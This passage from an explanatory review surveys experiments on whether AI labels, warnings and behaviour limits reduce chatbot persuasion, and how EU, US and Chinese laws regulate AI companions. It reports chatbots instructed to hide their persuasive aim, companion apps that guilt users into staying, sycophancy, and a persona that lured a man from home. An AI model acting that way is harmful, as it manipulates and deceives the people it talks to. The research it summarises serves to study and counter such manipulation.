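A campaign could settle part of the dispute cheaply by texting voters an opening question, randomly assigning those who reply to a chatbot that argues for the candidate or one that talks about something else, and surveying both groups after the election. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 1,600 people in each group. At a 1.7% reply rate, the campaign would have to text roughly 190,000 voters, and more if some ignored the survey. Comparing all the voters it texted with those it didn't would be far harder, because detecting an effect of 85 votes in 100,000 would take more than five million people in each group.

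## Whether labels, warnings and laws protect people

Thongbue Wongbandue set off to meet "Big sis Billie" even though the chat carried a notice that AI was generating the messages. Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China have made such notices one of their main protections. Most experiments on whether notices work have used text chatbots. A few have tested labels on AI-made pictures and videos, which is relevant to virtual influencers, but nobody seems to have tested a notice on an avatar that adapts to its viewer.

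### Telling people that they are talking to AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot. In the week before the requirement took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether knowing that a chatbot is an AI makes people harder to persuade (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They had 1,500 British adults talk to a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with information, using the instructions that had worked best in the earlier British research.

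People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the campaign's position, while those who saw the EU's "AI-generated" label, on a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, moved 13.1 points. The researchers could rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people shown the label, 97.8% remembered it. But it gave them no new information, because at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to a chatbot.

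An identity label can matter only if some people would otherwise think they were talking to a person. Researchers study that belief by having a chatbot write all the replies and telling some participants that a human is writing them. Three teams have done this, and each got a different result.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot argued against people's opinions on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Those who believed they were talking to AI argued less and changed their minds more. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy winning someone over but see no point in arguing with an AI because they think its position is fixed. They therefore just listen, without rehearsing the reasons for their own view as they would in an argument. In support of this, Tomaino reports that AI's advantage shrank when participants heard that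 the AI could be persuaded, or when the researchers gave them the goal of persuading it.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no difference in persuasion between people told they were talking to an AI and people told they were talking to an "expert". GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. In both groups, confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs. However, only 45% of the expert group clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI, so the groups' beliefs about their partner differed less than the researchers intended.

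Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found the opposite of Tomaino. Among 554 people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19, those who knew they were debating with AI lost 7 points of confidence in their theory, while those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker lost about 13. The second group also considered their debate partner more neutral than the first group did. But the researchers had removed roughly a third of the second group, 87 people, because they doubted the cover story, and people who believe a cover story may be easier to convince in general. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would have brought the group's average loss below 9 points, not far from the AI group's 7.

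The topic may explain some of the disagreement. People lose little by listening to a machine's views on exercise, but may care more about who is advising them on vaccines. Regulators can't count on an identity label to make people more guarded, and if Tomaino is right, it could sometimes make them less so. The label can still be worth having because it prevents a company from lying about who is speaking.

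### Labels on text, pictures and videos

Written messages give fewer clues than a chat does that an AI is behind them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written it and 31% thought an AI had. A label therefore gave many people new information, and 92% of those who saw one believed it. But the messages moved opinion by about 10 points with or without a label. The difference in effect between an AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a plausible range of about 2 points either way.

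Labels on pictures have more effect. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels lowered belief in what an AI-generated image implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This is probably because people treat photographs as evidence. A picture of a flooded street supports a claim about a flood only if somebody photographed the street, but the quality of an argument about taxes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

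A virtual influencer relies on both her appearance and the information in her caption. Her clear skin seems to show that a face cream works, and a label undermines that impression, but her caption may list the same ingredients as any other advertisement. This may partly explain why disclosure reduced engagement with realistic influencers in the field experiment with 1.8 million consumers. For videos, *From AI labels to trust* found that a label made them seem less authentic but did not directly change trust or willingness to share them.

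### Warnings about motives and bias

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order to conceal its aim. This group moved only 6.3 points, about half as far as the others. They argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a notice, so they had not simply given up on the chat.

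A much vaguer warning can also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom first read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, for example by presenting only one side of an issue. Participants then debated housing with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the model would take added no clear benefit.

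That 48% is an average of the percentage reductions across the topics. The warnings reduced the average shift of 8.4 points by about 2.1 points, or roughly a quarter, so the size of the benefit depends partly on how one combines the results. General trust in AI fell by less than a point, which could be due to chance.

Other warnings concern political bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to change their minds. Some people first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others also saw facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party. A third group read only a mild notice that AI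 systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than final authorities.

| What people learned beforehand | Experiment | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| An AI is speaking | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected |
| An AI wrote this message | Gallegos and colleagues | None detected |
| AI systems may be biased despite developers' efforts | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detected |
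| People can instruct AI to persuade or manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | Down 46% |
| This AI's training data favours the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Down 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Down 28% |
| This AI has instructions to persuade you, quoted in full | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Down by about half |

The notices that worked gave people a reason to suspect a motive or a slant, as persuasion knowledge theory would predict. The mild notice about bias resembles the reminders under many chat windows that AI can make mistakes, so those reminders may be equally ineffective. Participants also argued more after the strongest warnings in both the British experiment and the one on economic beliefs. If people normally let an AI's arguments pass because they see no point in replying, the warnings may help by getting them to argue back.

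A longer lesson also seems to work. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, and were then less susceptible to persuasive AI. Their knowledge of AI improved too, but people who knew more were no better at resisting persuasion. Something else about the exercise must have helped, perhaps the reminder to be suspicious.

All these experiments tested people soon after the warning. People who see the same warning every day may stop reading it, as most do with cookie notices. A warning about motives may also be less effective for shopping than for politics. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labelling titles as sponsored did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence on what people chose. A company with a hidden agenda will not voluntarily disclose its chatbot's instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr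 argue that disclosures of intent should be binding and open to audit.

### When a warning protects a mistake

In the experiment on economic beliefs, ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful and defended the consensus among economists, so the warnings helped people keep beliefs that were probably wrong. Among people who had held their belief strongly, 34% of those who saw no warning abandoned it, compared with 22% of those who had read about Altman.

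Everything in that warning was true. Republicans learned of Altman's donations to Democrats, and Democrats learned of his $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. A politician could use a similar warning to discredit any chatbot that contradicts them.

A good warning would make people resist bad arguments more than good ones. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that they have not tested whether theirs does. Researchers could test this by giving the same warning to people whose chatbot argues for something true and people whose chatbot argues for something false, and seeing whether it reduces persuasion more in the second group.

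### Limits on what a chatbot may do

Developers or regulators could instead restrict the chatbot's behaviour, so that protection depends less on users staying alert. Researchers have tested some of these restrictions better than others.

Good evidence supports an accuracy rule for questions where the truth is mostly on one side. Telling GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds. The rule should do little harm to honest persuasion, which owes much of its effect to accurate facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories without using facts reduced belief by about 7 points less than the usual version. But on questions such as tax or housing, a truthful chatbot can still present only the facts that suit its side.

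Slowing a chatbot down and shortening its replies can also make it less persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, this removed AI's lead over coached debaters. It would be a poor general rule, though, because it would also make chatbots worse at useful tasks such as explaining a tax form.

The best evidence on limiting friend-like behaviour comes from the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. People became less attached to the colder versions of the chatbot, and their emotional health was no worse for it. A limit would have to be fairly strict, because the chatbot was most appealing when it was moderately friendly, and a ban on only the most effusive behaviour would still allow that. However, the participants had no earlier relationship with the chatbot. Making an existing companion colder can cause grief, as it did among Replika's users, so a developer could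 apply the limit to new users first.

A narrower rule against manipulating users into staying when they try to leave would take away less of value to them, because the manipulative replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested gave people no obvious benefit from staying.

Break reminders have become law without much testing, and no published trial appears to have randomly assigned companion users to receive them or not. In the four-week trial of ChatGPT, even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, so a reminder after three hours would hardly ever have appeared. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that repeatedly reminding isolated people that their companion isn't human may deepen their distress, which would harm some of the people such reminders are meant to help.

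Outside audits can detect some problems. Without the companies' help, De Freitas and colleagues found large differences in how apps respond to goodbyes. An auditor who could only chat with the app would probably miss subtler influence, such as the covert chatbot's brief asides in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. Finding those would require access to the chatbot's instructions or to many users' logs.

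It is also unknown whether audits change what companies do. A researcher could test this by auditing 40 apps, publishing the results for a random half and auditing all 40 again six months later.

### The rules in outline

Governments have mostly chosen notices and, for AI companions, procedures for responding to users who mention suicide. The table lists the main rules as enacted or proposed.

| Rule | In force | Systems covered | Main requirement |
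|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | All three kinds | No manipulation that causes significant harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Conversational agents, many avatars and some virtual influencers | Disclosure of AI |
| New York's law on synthetic performers | June 2026 | Human-looking virtual influencers and avatars in advertisements | Conspicuous disclosure |
| New York's law on AI companions | November 2025 | AI companions | Crisis procedure and reminders that the companion isn't human |
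| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | AI companions | Crisis procedure, disclosure and extra protection for minors |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Published as a draft in December 2025 | Companions and avatars that offer emotional interaction | Limits on dependence and manipulation |

### The European Union

The AI Act comes closest to a general ban on manipulation. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

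That condition excludes much of what researchers have measured. Keeping someone in a companion app for an extra minute or so is hardly significant harm unless a regulator adds up many such instances. A covert campaign that moves opinion on universal basic income by a point might not count either, because no identifiable person has been harmed. A persona that lures a confused man out of his house is a much stronger case, but the regulator would still have to show that the technique was likely to cause the harm.

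Article 50 is easier to enforce. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing it on 2 August. The law firm Cooley explains that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Another law firm, Cobalt, notes that it left the main disclosure duties in place. Companies that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

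Article 50 doesn't require a company to tell users they are dealing with AI when this is obvious. This exception is sensible because nearly everyone in the British experiment already knew, but it means the duty applies mainly where people could be fooled. Article 50 also doesn't require operators to reveal that a chatbot is meant to persuade, which is the disclosure that halved persuasion. EU rules on political advertising require advertisers to identify themselves, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that those rules don't cover chatbots.

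The Act requires disclosure of deepfakes, but this rule may not cover virtual influencers. The Act defines deepfakes as realistic content resembling existing people, objects, places or events, and an invented woman in an invented flat may not resemble any of these. Companies must also mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect, and makers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The mark helps viewers only if a platform such as Instagram or TikTok reads it and displays a label.

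The rules are more specific about avatars that detect emotion. Operators must tell people when a system infers their feelings from biometric data, such as facial expressions or the sound of their voice. The Act classes these systems as high-risk, and further duties for them will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. These rules don't cover a text chatbot that infers sadness from what someone types, even though typed words may reveal more than a face does.

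### New York and California

New York's advertising law is the one most clearly aimed at virtual influencers. Anyone who makes an advertisement must conspicuously disclose a "synthetic performer", meaning a computer-made figure that looks like a human performer but isn't a recognisable real person. The law would probably cover Miquela, who looks human, when she promotes a handbag, but it would not cover Guggimon, who is a rabbit. It exempts audio advertisements and, in most cases, advertisements for films, television programmes and games in which the same figure appears.

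The law covers only advertisements. A company could use a virtual influencer's unlabeled posts about friends and clothes to build a bond with followers for a year, and disclose that the influencer is artificial only when it starts selling. The fines are $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, which a large brand could treat as a small campaign cost. Experiments suggest that a large label lowers a virtual influencer's credibility and a small one may not, so the law's effect will depend largely on how courts interpret "conspicuous".

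Two more laws cover AI companions. New York's requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator that doesn't comply. The law covers only companions that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters, so an operator might escape it by removing the unprompted questions.

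California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

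From July 2027, the operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These figures will be useful because almost everything now known about conversations with users in crisis comes from what companies have chosen to publish.

Neither companion law stops an app from acting hurt when an adult tries to leave, flattering its users, or recommending a sponsor's product. Early versions of the California bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and required independent audits, but legislators removed both provisions. The extra protections for minors depend on the operator knowing a user's age, and a 14-year-old can enter a false birth date.

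### China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, proposed the most ambitious rules. Its December 2025 draft covers services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally through text, pictures, sound or video, so it would apply to both text companions and avatars.

The draft would bar providers from making dependence or the replacement of human company a design goal. They could not use emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions, and would have to let them leave easily. These rules would apply directly to companion apps that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. Users would get a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a human would have to take over if someone expressed an intention to die by suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and providers could not imitate an elderly user's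 relatives.

Final measures can differ from a draft, so these details show what the regulator wanted more reliably than what companies must now do. The draft does less about virtual influencers who post to everyone and don't reply, though separate Chinese rules have required labels on many kinds of AI-generated content since September 2025. The draft also doesn't limit the government's own influence. It forbids content that the authorities consider a threat to national security or social order, and a chatbot that follows those rules can mislead people by omission.

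### Free expression, privacy and users who value companions

American lawmakers have less room to control what a chatbot may write. Courts usually accept a requirement to disclose a plain fact more readily than a restriction on content, which helps explain why the state laws rely on notices, even though identity notices do little to reduce persuasion. A ban on companion chatbots claiming to miss someone would be easier to challenge, since a novelist may write the same words for a character. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, because Judge Conway's early ruling in the Garcia case doesn't bind other courts.

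Rules against dependence also create a privacy problem. To notice that a user is becoming dependent or suicidal, a company has to monitor very personal conversations, and the same records would help it sell things to that user. The draft Chinese measures would have providers assess users' emotions and dependence. Limits on the companion's behaviour, such as a ban on guilt-inducing goodbyes, don't require this monitoring.

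Many adults like their companions as they are. A rule that made every companion cold might protect someone who is skipping classes to chat, but it would also take away a benefit from people like the woman in Chen and Hiniker's interviews whose companion had helped her make friends. The case for strict limits is stronger for children, who have less experience of relationships to compare with a companion. Companies could offer adults a less affectionate setting, but the popularity of the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment suggests that many would not choose it.
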